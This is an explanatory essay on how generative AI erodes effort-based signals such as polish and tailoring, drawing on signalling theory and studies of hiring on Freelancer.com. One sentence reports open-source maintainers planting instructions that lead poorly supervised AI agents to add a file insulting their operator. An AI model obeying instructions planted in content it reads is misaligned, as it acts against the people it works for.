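# Effort-based signals of credibility after generative AI, and what replaces them for people overseeing AI

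## What readers infer from visible effort

An effort-based signal is a visible feature of a piece of work, such as clean prose or a full list of references, that readers trust because it used to take skill or time to produce. People rely on such signals when deciding what to read, whom to hire or which findings to act on, because they don't have time to check everything themselves. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of job applicants, a signal works because it is harder for weak candidates to acquire than for strong ones. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code and images on request, now lets nearly everybody create effort-based signals with almost no effort.

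### An editor with fifty manuscripts

A journal editor might have fifty manuscripts and time to read ten of them closely. The authors are the senders, the parties who submit work, and the editor is the receiver, the party who must judge it. A sender can also be an AI system. The editor can see some properties of a manuscript without checking any of its claims, such as how its sentences read, how long it is, whether its tables are neat, and how many works it cites. These are surface features, and she can skim all fifty manuscripts for them in an afternoon.

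Four surface features mattered most to readers. Fluent prose suggested that the author understood the material, since it is hard to write clearly about something one only half understands. Length and careful formatting suggested that the author had put in a lot of work. Tailoring, such as a cover letter that discussed the journal's recent articles, suggested that the sender had thought about the recipient and was not sending the same paper to twenty journals. Citations suggested that the author had read the earlier work and had support for the claims.

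Visible effort was never proof of quality, but it was reasonable to treat it as a sign of quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychology of art, argues that papers, books and paintings that took a long time to create and revise are usually better, other things being equal, though a quick inspiration is occasionally an exception.

The editor may have used visible effort to judge whether the claims were true, whether the author understood them well enough to answer the referees' questions, or just whether the author cared enough to spend time on the paper, in which case it might deserve some of hers. Visible effort was evidence for all three, so she rarely had to say which one she was looking for.

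A writer can care about a subject, understand it or be right about it without doing all three. A student can copy out a correct proof without understanding it, and a devoted crank can spend twenty years on a false theory. Many recent complaints about AI prose are about whether the writer cared. *When Fluency Is Free*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fluency used to imply intentionality and so marked a text as worth reading. *My polish costs nothing*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, describes human writing as an investment of the author's time and sometimes reputation. But a sincere text that took a lot of work can still be wrong.

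Readers need a different replacement for each thing they used to infer from effort. A reader who wants to know whether a claim is true can test it, whoever wrote it. Someone has to question the author to find out whether the author understands the claim, because testing it doesn't show this. If the reader wants evidence of care, the sender has to give up or risk something that a chatbot cannot supply, such as an hour in person or their reputation.

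### How much a polished page tells the reader

As an invented example, suppose ten of the editor's fifty manuscripts are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones are polished. That makes eight good polished manuscripts and eight bad ones, so a polished manuscript has a 50% chance of being good, compared with 20% for the whole pile. If the editor takes her ten close reads from the polished manuscripts, she can expect to find five good ones, rather than the two she could expect from picking at random.

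The number that governs this is the likelihood ratio: how much more often a feature appears in good work than in bad work. Here it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The rule for using it is simplest in odds:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

The editor starts at odds of 1 to 4, multiplies by 4, and arrives at 1 to 1, which is the 50%.

Suppose that every author now has a writing assistant, so that 98% of the good manuscripts and 95% of the bad ones are polished. The ratio of these rates falls to about 1.03. About 48 of the fifty manuscripts are now polished, 38 of them bad, and a polished one has a 20.5% chance of being good. Her ten close reads yield about two good papers, the same as if she had chosen at random. The good papers are no worse than before, but more of the bad ones now look like them. If the ratio were exactly 1, polish would give her no information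 about a paper's quality.

A sloppy manuscript in the second pile still has a low chance of being good, about 9%. But only about two of the fifty are sloppy, so she saves almost no time by throwing them out.

Looking at several features together does not help the reader much either. Two independent features with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would raise her estimate from 20% to 80%. But a chatbot can produce fluent prose, tidy headings, a tailored cover letter and a reference list from one request, so these features are not independent, and together they count for little more than one of them alone.

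The ratio can also drop below 1, and the feature then counts against the work. In *Legibility of Effort*, the programmer Nolen Royalty (2026) describes reacting this way to websites in what the essay calls the default style of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, such as a warm cream background with one accented word in the headline. Royalty sees nothing objectively wrong with the design but assumes that the maker put little thought into the rest of the site, and admits that this is unfair.

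### Judging quality by hours

*The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt, 2004) tested whether people judge quality by effort, and gave the habit its name. The researchers showed people the same object with different accounts of how long it had taken to make. Readers rated a poem more highly, and thought it worth more money, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. The researchers also told half the participants that the first of two paintings had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and told the other half the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours about as much as novices did.

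The third experiment is the most useful for an editor. Participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armour, and were told that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece. Half saw the picture of it at low resolution. The stated hours affected ratings more when the picture was blurred and people had less to go on. An editor judging a manuscript from outside their specialty also has less to go on.

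Ziano and colleagues reran the first two experiments in 2023, with mixed results, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The painting result replicated, but the poem result failed at the first attempt and was mixed at the second. How people judge quality from effort also depends on what they believe good work requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent, and found that this changed how participants inferred quality from hours spent.

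Readers still assume that fluent text took a person considerable time to write unless they are told an AI wrote it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude write two stories of about 200 words. Each reader saw one story, with a human author label, an AI author label or no author label, and estimated how long it had taken to write. The average estimate was 148 minutes with the human label, 6 minutes with the AI label and 75 minutes with no label. These are geometric means, which reduce the effect of extreme guesses.

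Yet the labels made no reliable difference to how much people enjoyed the stories or how creative they found them. People who guessed that a story took longer to write did tend to enjoy it more (a correlation of 0.29), but Todasco and Cesare did not manipulate the guesses directly, and people who liked a story may have assumed that it took longer. If cutting the guessed time by a factor of more than twenty barely changes the ratings, perceived effort probably has only a modest effect on them, at least for a short story that a reader can judge by reading it. The sample of 254 was too small to rule out a small effect.

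People also respond to displays of effort. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative work and found that process videos and records of time spent did most to raise its perceived authenticity and value. The same cues improved the students' view of AI-generated work. Visible imperfections did little, which suggests that adding typos to an email to prove a person wrote it, as Royalty says some people joke about doing, may not work. The survey was small and about art, but a sender can produce a record of effort too, so a receiver has to ask how hard it would be to fake.

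### Easy reading and truth

The second habit is that people tend to believe what they can take in easily. This subjective ease is called processing fluency. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the experiment most often cited for this, in which students saw statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. According to a longer abstract of the paper, the experiment used 229 undergraduates and 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, in type that was either easy to see (blue or red) or somewhat harder (green, yellow or light blue). Although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the others at chance.

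The effect of legibility on judgments of truth was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that varied colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not rate them as truer, and a meta-analysis that added the earlier studies left the effect looking less robust than researchers had thought. There is far more evidence for repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants on the tendency to rate a statement as truer on meeting it again. Wording can matter too. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes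 an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than a version ending in "conjointly". These studies tested statements, so it would be rash to apply their effect sizes to a forty-page manuscript.

Judging a claim by how easy it is to process is not always a mistake, and one referee of the meta-analysis objected to treating it as one (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Claims that are easy to process do tend to be coherent, to fit what a person already knows and to have social consensus behind them. But the referee wrote that people are insensitive to where the ease comes from, so when a readable typeface makes an argument easier to process, they mistake that ease for a sign that the argument is coherent.

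Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the editor's odds, to calculate that trusting easy statements beats guessing whenever more than half of the statements a person meets are true. Suppose 90% of familiar statements are true and people call 60% of familiar statements true, roughly the rate in one experiment. They would then be right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

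The derivation assumes that true and false statements become fluent equally often, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The chance that a fluent statement is true is then the share of true statements in circulation. Readers who trust fluency do well if most of what they read is true, but fluency doesn't help them tell true statements from false ones. Under the same assumption, an editor who receives one good submission in five would find that only one in five of the fluent submissions is good.

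People's tendency to judge easy-to-read statements as truer can change with experience. Reber and Unkelbach report a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easy-to-read ones were always false. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements as truer. Readers who see enough fluent but bad writing may well come to distrust fluency too, which would hurt honest people who write well.

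### Who oversees AI work, and what reaches them

An overseer is a person responsible for accepting, rejecting or acting on work done by an AI system. Many people now have this role without having sought it, such as the maintainers of open-source software, who decide which outside changes go into a shared program. In January 2026 the whiteboard tool tldraw began automatically closing proposed changes from outside contributors, after a rise in contributions generated entirely by AI tools. Royalty argues that spam is only part of the problem, and that reviewing strangers' code was worth the effort when bad code was easy to spot, which it no longer is. Some maintainers now plant instructions that lead a badly supervised AI agent to add a file calling its operator "a sad, dumb little AI driver".

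Copies of a project can look as finished as the original. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, wrote in May 2026 that an interesting project attracts copies within hours, many with their own marketing website, a paid-for domain and a story on social media about why the copy is the way forward. Readers respond by relying on people they already know. In the post *Generating words?*, software engineer Brandur recalls reading long blog posts without a second thought a year earlier, but now starts skimming after two paragraphs unless a trusted author wrote the post.

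Teachers are in a similar position with essays. In *Fluency is not evidence of quality*, Rowe (2026) accepts that trusting fluent student writing was never irrational, but warns against looking instead for mistakes that AI systems currently make, such as invented references. That check works only while the systems keep making those mistakes.

An engineer who hands tasks to AI agents knows who the sender is, so whether the author cared hardly comes up. Royalty quotes one such engineer, Sunil Pai, who wonders whether he feels exhausted because the agents do all the easy parts and leave him the hard ones. In one respect his position is worse than that of the editor, whose fifty manuscripts come from fifty authors, some of whom may still write their own sentences. The work Pai reviews all comes from much the same source, in much the same clean style, whether or not it is sound.

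## Why a signal informs: the cost gap between strong and weak senders

Polish helped the editor choose among her fifty manuscripts because good papers had it more often than bad ones. The likelihood ratio measures this difference but doesn't explain it. People who wrote bad papers also wanted to publish, so something must have kept most of them from polishing their work as thoroughly. The standard explanation in economics is that polishing took them more effort.

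### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked this out for hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out for some time after hiring them, so Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer does see the applicant's other characteristics. Spence calls the ones an applicant can change at some cost, such as education, "signals", and the ones they can't change, such as age, "indices".

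In Spence's argument, job applicants differ in an ability that the employer would pay for but can't observe. They can all send a signal, but its cost, which includes time and mental strain as well as money, is higher for the less able. The employer offers higher pay to anyone who sends it. If the employer asks for the right amount of the signal, the extra pay exceeds the cost for the more able applicants but not for the others. The employer later finds that the hires with the signal are more productive, and keeps paying them more. Spence calls the employer's belief that the signal indicates ability self-confirming, and the stable state it produces an equilibrium.

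In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one 1. Each unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and less able workers 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts them perfectly. If the requirement were lower, less able workers would meet it too, and if it were higher, no one would. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, so raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 units costs able workers more without improving the sorting. If half the applicants are able, everyone would be better off if nobody signalled.

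Separation means that strong and weak senders send different signals, and pooling means that they send the same one. Spence's model also has pooling equilibria. If the employer assumes that anyone without the education is unproductive, and the education costs little enough, everyone gets it. The employer then can't infer anything about ability from it, but every applicant still needs it. This can happen even if education costs everyone the same.

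### Making the signal cheap

Suppose being taken for a strong sender is worth 6, and a unit of polish costs a strong sender 1 and a weak sender 3. Two units would cost the weak sender 6, all they stand to gain, so they send none, assuming people don't bother when they would only break even. Two units cost the strong sender only 2, for a net gain of 4. The cost gap at two units, meaning the difference between the weak sender's cost and the strong sender's, is also 4.

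Now suppose that AI cuts the costs to 0.10 for the strong and 0.12 for the weak. Two units would cost the weak sender only 0.24, so they would happily send them. It now takes 6 ÷ 0.12 = 50 units to put them off, and these cost the strong sender 5. Each unit is ten times cheaper for the strong sender than before, yet they spend two and a half times as much in total. In general:

units needed = reward ÷ weak sender's cost per unit

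strong sender's total cost = reward × (strong sender's cost per unit ÷ weak sender's cost per unit)

Sending 50 units may not be possible, because beyond some point more polish on a cover letter makes no visible difference. If the maximum is 10 units, sending all of them costs the weak sender 1.20 and the strong sender 1. If half of all senders are strong, a reader who can't tell them apart will value each at 3, halfway between 0 and 6. Everyone therefore sends 10 units, because anyone who sent fewer would look weak.

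| | Without AI | With AI, no limit | With AI, at most 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sent by the strong | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Units sent by the weak | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Strong sender's net gain | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak sender's net gain | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Can the reader tell them apart? | Yes | Yes | No |

The ratio of the two costs determines how much strong senders must spend, but when the number of units is limited, the weak sender's cost per unit determines whether separation is possible. If AI had cut both costs by a factor of ten, to 0.10 and 0.30, the ratio would be unchanged and strong senders would still spend only 2. But they would need 20 units to separate, so a limit of 10 would still make separation impossible. With that limit, a unit has to cost the weak sender at least 0.60.

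Spence noted that if people could get education only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would be too little to distinguish the able people in his example, and three would cost them too much. Separating strong senders from weak ones therefore requires both a cost gap and an available signal of the right size.

The table also shows that strong senders do better in the pool, where they keep 2, than by separating at 50 units, where they keep 1. Only the reader is worse off in the pool. But if fewer than one sender in five were strong, the average sender would be worth less than 1.20, and some weak senders would give up polishing, so polish would still carry a little information.

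Readers who can't make a signal harder to fake can still reduce the reward for faking it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters for both typical and strong students. When a strong letter takes the professor 4 units of effort, the employer can take such letters into account two-thirds of the time without giving the professor a reason to write them for everybody. When AI cuts the effort to 1 unit, the employer has to reduce this to one-sixth. The employer then hires students less often, and the professor is worse off too, because the professor has no way to promise not to use the AI.

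### Cheap talk and proof

If AI makes a signal nearly effortless for everyone, the signal becomes what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no effort or money to send, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform to the extent that the sender and the receiver want the same thing. A hiker can usually trust a stranger's directions, since the stranger gains nothing by misleading them. But *Issues in Communication Game* explains that senders who know different things must also want the receiver to do different things, because otherwise they would all send the same message. Job applicants all want the job whatever their ability, so an employer learns nothing from "I am a careful worker". *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) concludes from data on the job site Freelancer.com that AI can turn written applications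 into cheap talk of this kind.

Verifiable disclosure works without a cost gap or shared interests. The sender may keep quiet but can't lie, because the receiver can check whatever the sender shows. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that senders then tend to reveal the information voluntarily. Suppose four programmers' code passes 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of a client's tests, and each can choose whether to show the results. If they all kept quiet, the client would assume the average, 60%, so the best two gain by showing theirs. The client then assumes that the remaining two average 40%, so the programmer with 50% also shows theirs, and the client can work out that the silent one has the worst code.

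This works only if the client can easily check the results and knows that every programmer has some to show. If a programmer can fake a test log that the client can't tell from a real one, showing a log is cheap talk again.

In a single job application, the good prose can be a signal, the applicant's stated enthusiasm for the company cheap talk, and a link to a working program disclosure. AI has affected the prose by far the most, because stating enthusiasm never took effort and the employer can still run the program.

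### Do honest signals have to be wasteful?

Biologists have argued about a similar idea for fifty years. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's tail reliably signal a male's quality because they are a handicap that lowers his chances of survival. He later added that signals have to be wasteful, and that the waste keeps them honest. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he believed vindicated Zahavi. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes Grafen's conclusion that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

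Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. In that model, signals are honest if each further increase in the signal costs low-quality males more than high-quality males. This is the same condition as Spence's, and it doesn't require waste. Selection in the model favours males who signal as efficiently as they can. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out which cost functions keep signals honest across a broad class of models. They found that the equilibrium cost to honest senders can take any value, even a negative one, in which case the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does.

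In the worked example, suppose that strong senders enjoy writing, so each unit of polish is worth 0.50 to them instead of costing them 1. Two units still separate them from weak senders, for whom two units would still cost 6. The cost of faking deters weak senders, and the cost to strong senders doesn't affect that decision.

Making a signal more costly for everyone is therefore a poor way to repair it. In the case with a limit of 10 units, a journal could keep weak senders out by adding a flat cost of 4.80 to every submission, for example by insisting on handwritten manuscripts. But this would raise strong senders' total cost to 5.80 and leave them a net gain of only 0.20. A cost that falls mainly on fakers is much better, such as a submission fee that the journal refunds when it accepts a paper. Penn and Számadó add that a difference in benefits can also keep signals honest. A weak applicant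 who expects to lose the job within a month gains less from being taken for strong, so a smaller required signal is enough to deter them.

### When a company sells the imitation

The examples so far take the cost of using AI as given, but a company sets the price, and the price affects who can imitate whom. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this market. Senders have either high or low ability and can signal it in two ways. One is an artefact, such as a cover letter, which they can produce with or without paid AI help, and the receiver can't tell which. The other is a hard signal, such as a supervised work trial, which they have to produce alone. High-ability senders have a larger relative advantage in the hard signal, but the receiver can offer only a limited number of work trials.

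Vaccari finds that AI can lower welfare even when the receiver still learns everyone's ability. The numbers used above illustrate his mechanism, assuming no work trials and no limit on polish. Doing the work by hand costs the strong sender 1 per unit and the weak sender 3. The AI company charges 0.90 per unit, and editing each unit costs the strong sender 0.10 and the weak sender 0.20. With AI, the strong sender's cost stays at 1 per unit, but the weak sender's falls from 3 to 1.10. To separate, the strong sender must now produce 6 ÷ 1.10, or about 5.45 units, at a total cost of 5.45 instead of 2.

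Some of that money goes to the company as profit and isn't used up. If computing costs the company 0.40 per unit, its profit is 0.50 per unit, or about 2.73 from each strong sender. The other 2.73 pays for editing and computing, compared with the 2 that strong senders used up when they wrote by hand. So society spends about a third more on signalling, and the receiver learns the same thing as they would without AI. With other numbers, AI can save enough work to make up for the extra signalling.

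Competition between AI companies makes this problem worse. If rivals with the same tool push the price down to the computing cost of 0.40, each unit costs the strong sender 0.50 and the weak sender 0.60. Separation then takes 10 units, and the strong sender spends 5, all of it on editing and computing. Vaccari proves that competition uses more resources than monopoly whenever both lead to separation with the same technology and the AI saves resources for strong senders.

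A company can also profit from making its AI tool more useful to weak senders, even though they never buy it. The improvement makes imitation easier, so strong senders have to buy more AI help to stand out. In one of Vaccari's numerical examples, such improvements make the artefact required to stand out about 17% larger and leave welfare lower than with the company's older tool. Signalling without any AI would have used even more resources in that example, so the result is an argument against the upgrade but not against AI assistance in general.

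AI can also lead to pooling in this model, even though the same letter still costs weak senders more than strong ones. Suppose the tool has a membership fee. Weak senders save more effort by using it, so they subscribe first, while strong senders still write by hand. Over some range, each further improvement to the letter then costs weak senders less than strong ones. A slightly better letter no longer identifies a strong sender, and if a much better one would cost strong senders more than being recognized is worth to them, everybody sends the same letter. Pooling can also be partial, with only some weak senders matching the strong senders' letter.

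Adding enough work trials always helps, because once the trials alone can deter weak senders, nobody needs the artefact. But Vaccari constructs a case where a partial increase makes things worse. The reward for being taken for strong is 1, and 95% of senders are strong. With no trials, the company sells its AI to strong senders, and the signals reveal everyone's ability. Then an outside rule requires the receiver to offer trials long enough to cost a weak sender 0.90. This cancels most of the reward a weak sender could gain by passing for strong, so strong senders need much less AI help. The company now earns more by redesigning its tool for weak senders, who use it to match the strong ones. Everyone then sends the same signals, and the receiver knows only that 95% of senders are strong.

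This example proves that the reversal can happen, but it uses one AI company and numbers chosen to produce the reversal, so it doesn't show how often that would happen. A receiver who foresaw the result wouldn't choose the extra capacity, so the example needs an outside rule to impose it. In practice, a work trial may do little good if a weak candidate can nearly afford to fake their way through it and the company selling AI help can respond to the trial.

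Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find a similar arms race in a model with a continuous range of abilities. Workers early in their careers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. When less able workers do this, abler ones have to submit more to stand out. Unless the AI is very cheap, the ablest workers, who buy nothing, work harder than they did before it existed. If the output has no value in itself, as with a student's problem set, AI leaves every worker it affects worse off in the separating equilibrium. If the output is valuable and the AI is cheap enough, everyone gains.

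In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, effort also builds skill, so people who stop working lose the chance to build it. As the price of AI output approaches zero and the output has no value, effort falls to zero, and the most able workers end up no better off than the least able. Employers can still tell them apart up to that point, but only because the model lets workers submit as much output as they like. A student who hands in one essay, or an applicant who sends one letter, is in the same situation as workers with a limit of 10 units.

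### When bad writing was only noise

All of this assumes that writing well was a sign of something the reader wanted. If it wasn't, the reader may be better off when everyone writes well. *How will Generative AI impact Communication?* (Gans, 2024) compares a model in which clear writing saves the reader work with one in which visible effort is only a signal.

To illustrate the model with clear writing, suppose that one message in five is good, that a good message is worth 10 to the reader and a bad one nothing, and that reading a message takes effort worth 4. The average message is worth only 2, so the reader reads nothing. Now suppose senders can put in extra effort to write clearly, which reduces the effort of reading to 1.50. When writing clearly is hard, only the senders of good messages do it, since they have more to gain. The reader reads only the clear messages and gains an average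 of 1.70 per message received. When AI makes clear writing easy for everyone, the reader reads every message but gains an average of only 0.50. This is better than reading nothing, but worse than when clarity also identified the good messages.

In Gans's other model, clarity saves the reader no work, and AI makes real effort harder to recognise, so fewer good messages get through. In Gans's example formula, if a given amount of effort becomes half as likely to show, senders of good messages also put in less effort, so only a quarter as many of their messages get through.

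The best evidence for the benign case is a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, gave some of them software that corrected their writing but didn't generate text. Employers hired these jobseekers 8% more often, at 10% higher wages. If good writing had been a valuable signal of ability, employers should have ended up with worse workers and been less satisfied. The researchers found no evidence of this, and suggest that clearer writing helped employers see what applicants could do. They could have missed a small decline, though. By the conservative calculation in a 2023 version of the paper, they had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 standard deviations among the extra hires.

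Software that corrects text and software that generates it can have opposite effects on an employer's ability to find qualified applicants. In an invented example, four people apply for an accounting job. Knowing accounting adds 2 points to an application, and writing well adds 3. The accountant who writes well scores 5, the good writer who knows no accounting scores 3, the accountant who writes badly scores 2, and the applicant with neither skill scores 0. An employer who interviews the top two meets only one accountant. If software corrects everyone's writing, all four get the 3 points for writing well. Both accountants then score 5 and the others score 3, so the employer meets both accountants. But if the software can also generate text that reads as if the applicant knows accounting, all four score 5 and the employer has to pick at random.

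Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, give a more general condition. They treat the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and some random noise. AI helps the reader if experts get a much larger boost than non-experts, which spreads the pitches out. A slightly larger boost isn't enough, because the boost also varies between people for reasons unrelated to expertise, and this variation is itself noise. (A much smaller boost for experts could also help, since readers would learn to look for the worst pitches, but the authors think this unlikely.)

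They tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or startups, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. People with hiring or investing experience then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing whether the writer had used ChatGPT. By the measures the researchers emphasise, ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Answering "50%" every time would have given a lower error, 0.25, so the pitches were a poor guide to expertise even before ChatGPT and contained little information that it could remove.

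The effect was reversed for writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the non-experts, and evaluators judged the group more accurately. One plausible reason is that the experts knew the English terms of their field and could use them to steer the chatbot. AI systems now need much less steering than ChatGPT did in 2023, so the experts' advantage has probably shrunk.

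AI help therefore makes a document more informative when it removes differences irrelevant to what the reader wants to know and leaves the sender to supply the rest. A grammar checker does this for an accountant's job application. A chatbot that writes the whole application makes it less informative, because it supplies the part that only a capable applicant could otherwise have written. For a job where writing is the work, such as copywriting, even a grammar checker can hide what the employer needs to see.

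## Fluent and tailored writing in hiring and peer review

The best evidence on whether AI help makes documents more or less informative comes from hiring, because some job sites record both what applicants wrote and how employers responded.

### What employers paid for tailoring

On Freelancer.com, employers post small one-off jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says an employer there gets around 60 applications within a few minutes. Few people would read 60 proposals closely for a $150 job, so applicants benefited from showing that they had at least read the job post.

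In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Jesse Silbert estimated how much a tailored proposal helped applicants. They collected about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and had a language model score about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood the task, and four were about general quality, such as whether the English was clear. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and the tailoring questions counted double. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same person got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

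The researchers put a dollar value on the score by estimating how much a higher score raised an applicant's chance of getting the job, and how large a price cut would have raised it by the same amount. They did the same for the site's reputation score, which summarises a freelancer's past work and reviews.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (out of 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
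| Standard deviation of proposal scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The value of a better proposal fell by 42%, even though proposals varied more than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they cared less about the difference.

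Employers had good reason to care less about tailored proposals. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer between opening a job post and applying wrote more tailored proposals, and those who were hired were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time was only about a minute and a half. In the later period, time spent still predicted a five-star rating almost as well as before, but the proposal's score for tailoring no longer did. The later sample of 1,659 hires was small, but large enough to rule out a link between score and rating as strong as the old one. Employers can't see how long an applicant spent, so they had lost their only way to judge effort, which still predicted how the job would go.

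Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the pattern reversed, and people who spent longer submitted less tailored text. The tool's drafts averaged a score of 11.9, more than twice the old average, so rewriting one probably tended to lower its score.

### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert also built a Spence-style model of the pre-ChatGPT market and used it to simulate hiring without proposals. Employers in the simulation could see only each applicant's price, country, reputation and time of arrival. They hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than they did with proposals, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

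Part of the reason is that employers knew much less about workers' ability, since reputation and the other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of its variation. Another is that more able workers tended to need higher pay to take a job, so they lost out when everyone had to compete on price. Employers ended up about as well off as before because wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on proposals.

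These figures describe an extreme case. On the real site, employers in 2024 still valued a tailored proposal more than half as much as before. The researchers couldn't observe ability directly, so they inferred it from the effort people put into their proposals and what they charged. If some people wrote careful proposals only because they had time to spare, the model would overestimate their ability. Still, AI systems write far better now than in 2024, so real markets may have moved closer to the simulated one.

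### The month an AI writer arrived

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched an AI tool that wrote a proposal with one click. It gave no advance notice, only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) used this rollout to study the tool's effects, with data on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post.

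They first examined how the tool changed the letters, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If letters from members with the tool became 5 points more tailored and letters from everyone else became 2 points more tailored, the estimated effect of the tool is 3 points, because whatever else changed should have affected both groups. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and people on paid plans may have been quicker to use it, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-4's effect had stabilized by the time the tool arrived.

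Access to the tool made letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored on average. Many members with access rarely used it, and the estimated effect of using it was far larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. People who had previously sent generic letters gained the most, as one would expect if the tool helped weak senders imitate strong ones. Access also seemed to raise an applicant's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5%, but this result didn't hold up in the researchers' checks.

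After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Every employer was exposed to the change, so these results compare the whole market before and after, without an unaffected control group. Some of the fall could therefore be due to GPT-4 or to something else that happened that spring. But the fall appeared within the first month and was steeper for letters written with the tool, which suggests that the tool caused much of it.

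The tool also affected applicants who didn't use it. Tailoring became 70% less predictive of a callback for letters written with the tool, and 36% less predictive for all other letters. Some of the other applicants may have used ChatGPT, but those who still wrote careful letters by hand lost part of their advantage because employers couldn't tell them apart from people who had generated theirs by clicking a button.

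Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between an applicant's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, which fits the rise from $28 to $46 in the table above. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in asking prices. This is consistent with the simulation, because a market can fill the same share of jobs with different people. It also suggests that work histories replaced some of the information employers used to get from letters, at least over a few months and on a site where reviews are easy to find.

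### Cover letters for graduate jobs

Recent graduates applying for a first job have no such reviews. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company, who didn't know about the experiment, then graded each letter.

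The letters written with ChatGPT got slightly better grades, by about 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters improved most. But the recruiters were not noticeably more willing to interview the students who had used it. The improvement came mainly in the opening and closing paragraphs, while the recruiters' decisions depended mostly on the letter's clarity and how well the student explained their motivation. About 73% of the students with ChatGPT asked it to write or improve the motivation section, but this made no reliable difference to that section's grade. ChatGPT cut language errors by more than a third, but it also used longer words and made the letters harder to read, which may be why the recruiters didn't find them clearer.

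In 2024, then, ChatGPT could imitate the parts of a letter that mattered least. The students used GPT-3.5, the best free version at the time, and it had only the information they typed in. A current system with access to a student's coursework and emails could probably write a much more convincing account of their motivation, so this part of the result is likely out of date. The sample was also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect on interviews.

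### Why the grammar checker didn't hurt employers

The grammar checker that Wiles and colleagues tested helped jobseekers, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. The tool studied on Freelancer.com changed different things, which may explain why the evidence from there seems to conflict with this result.

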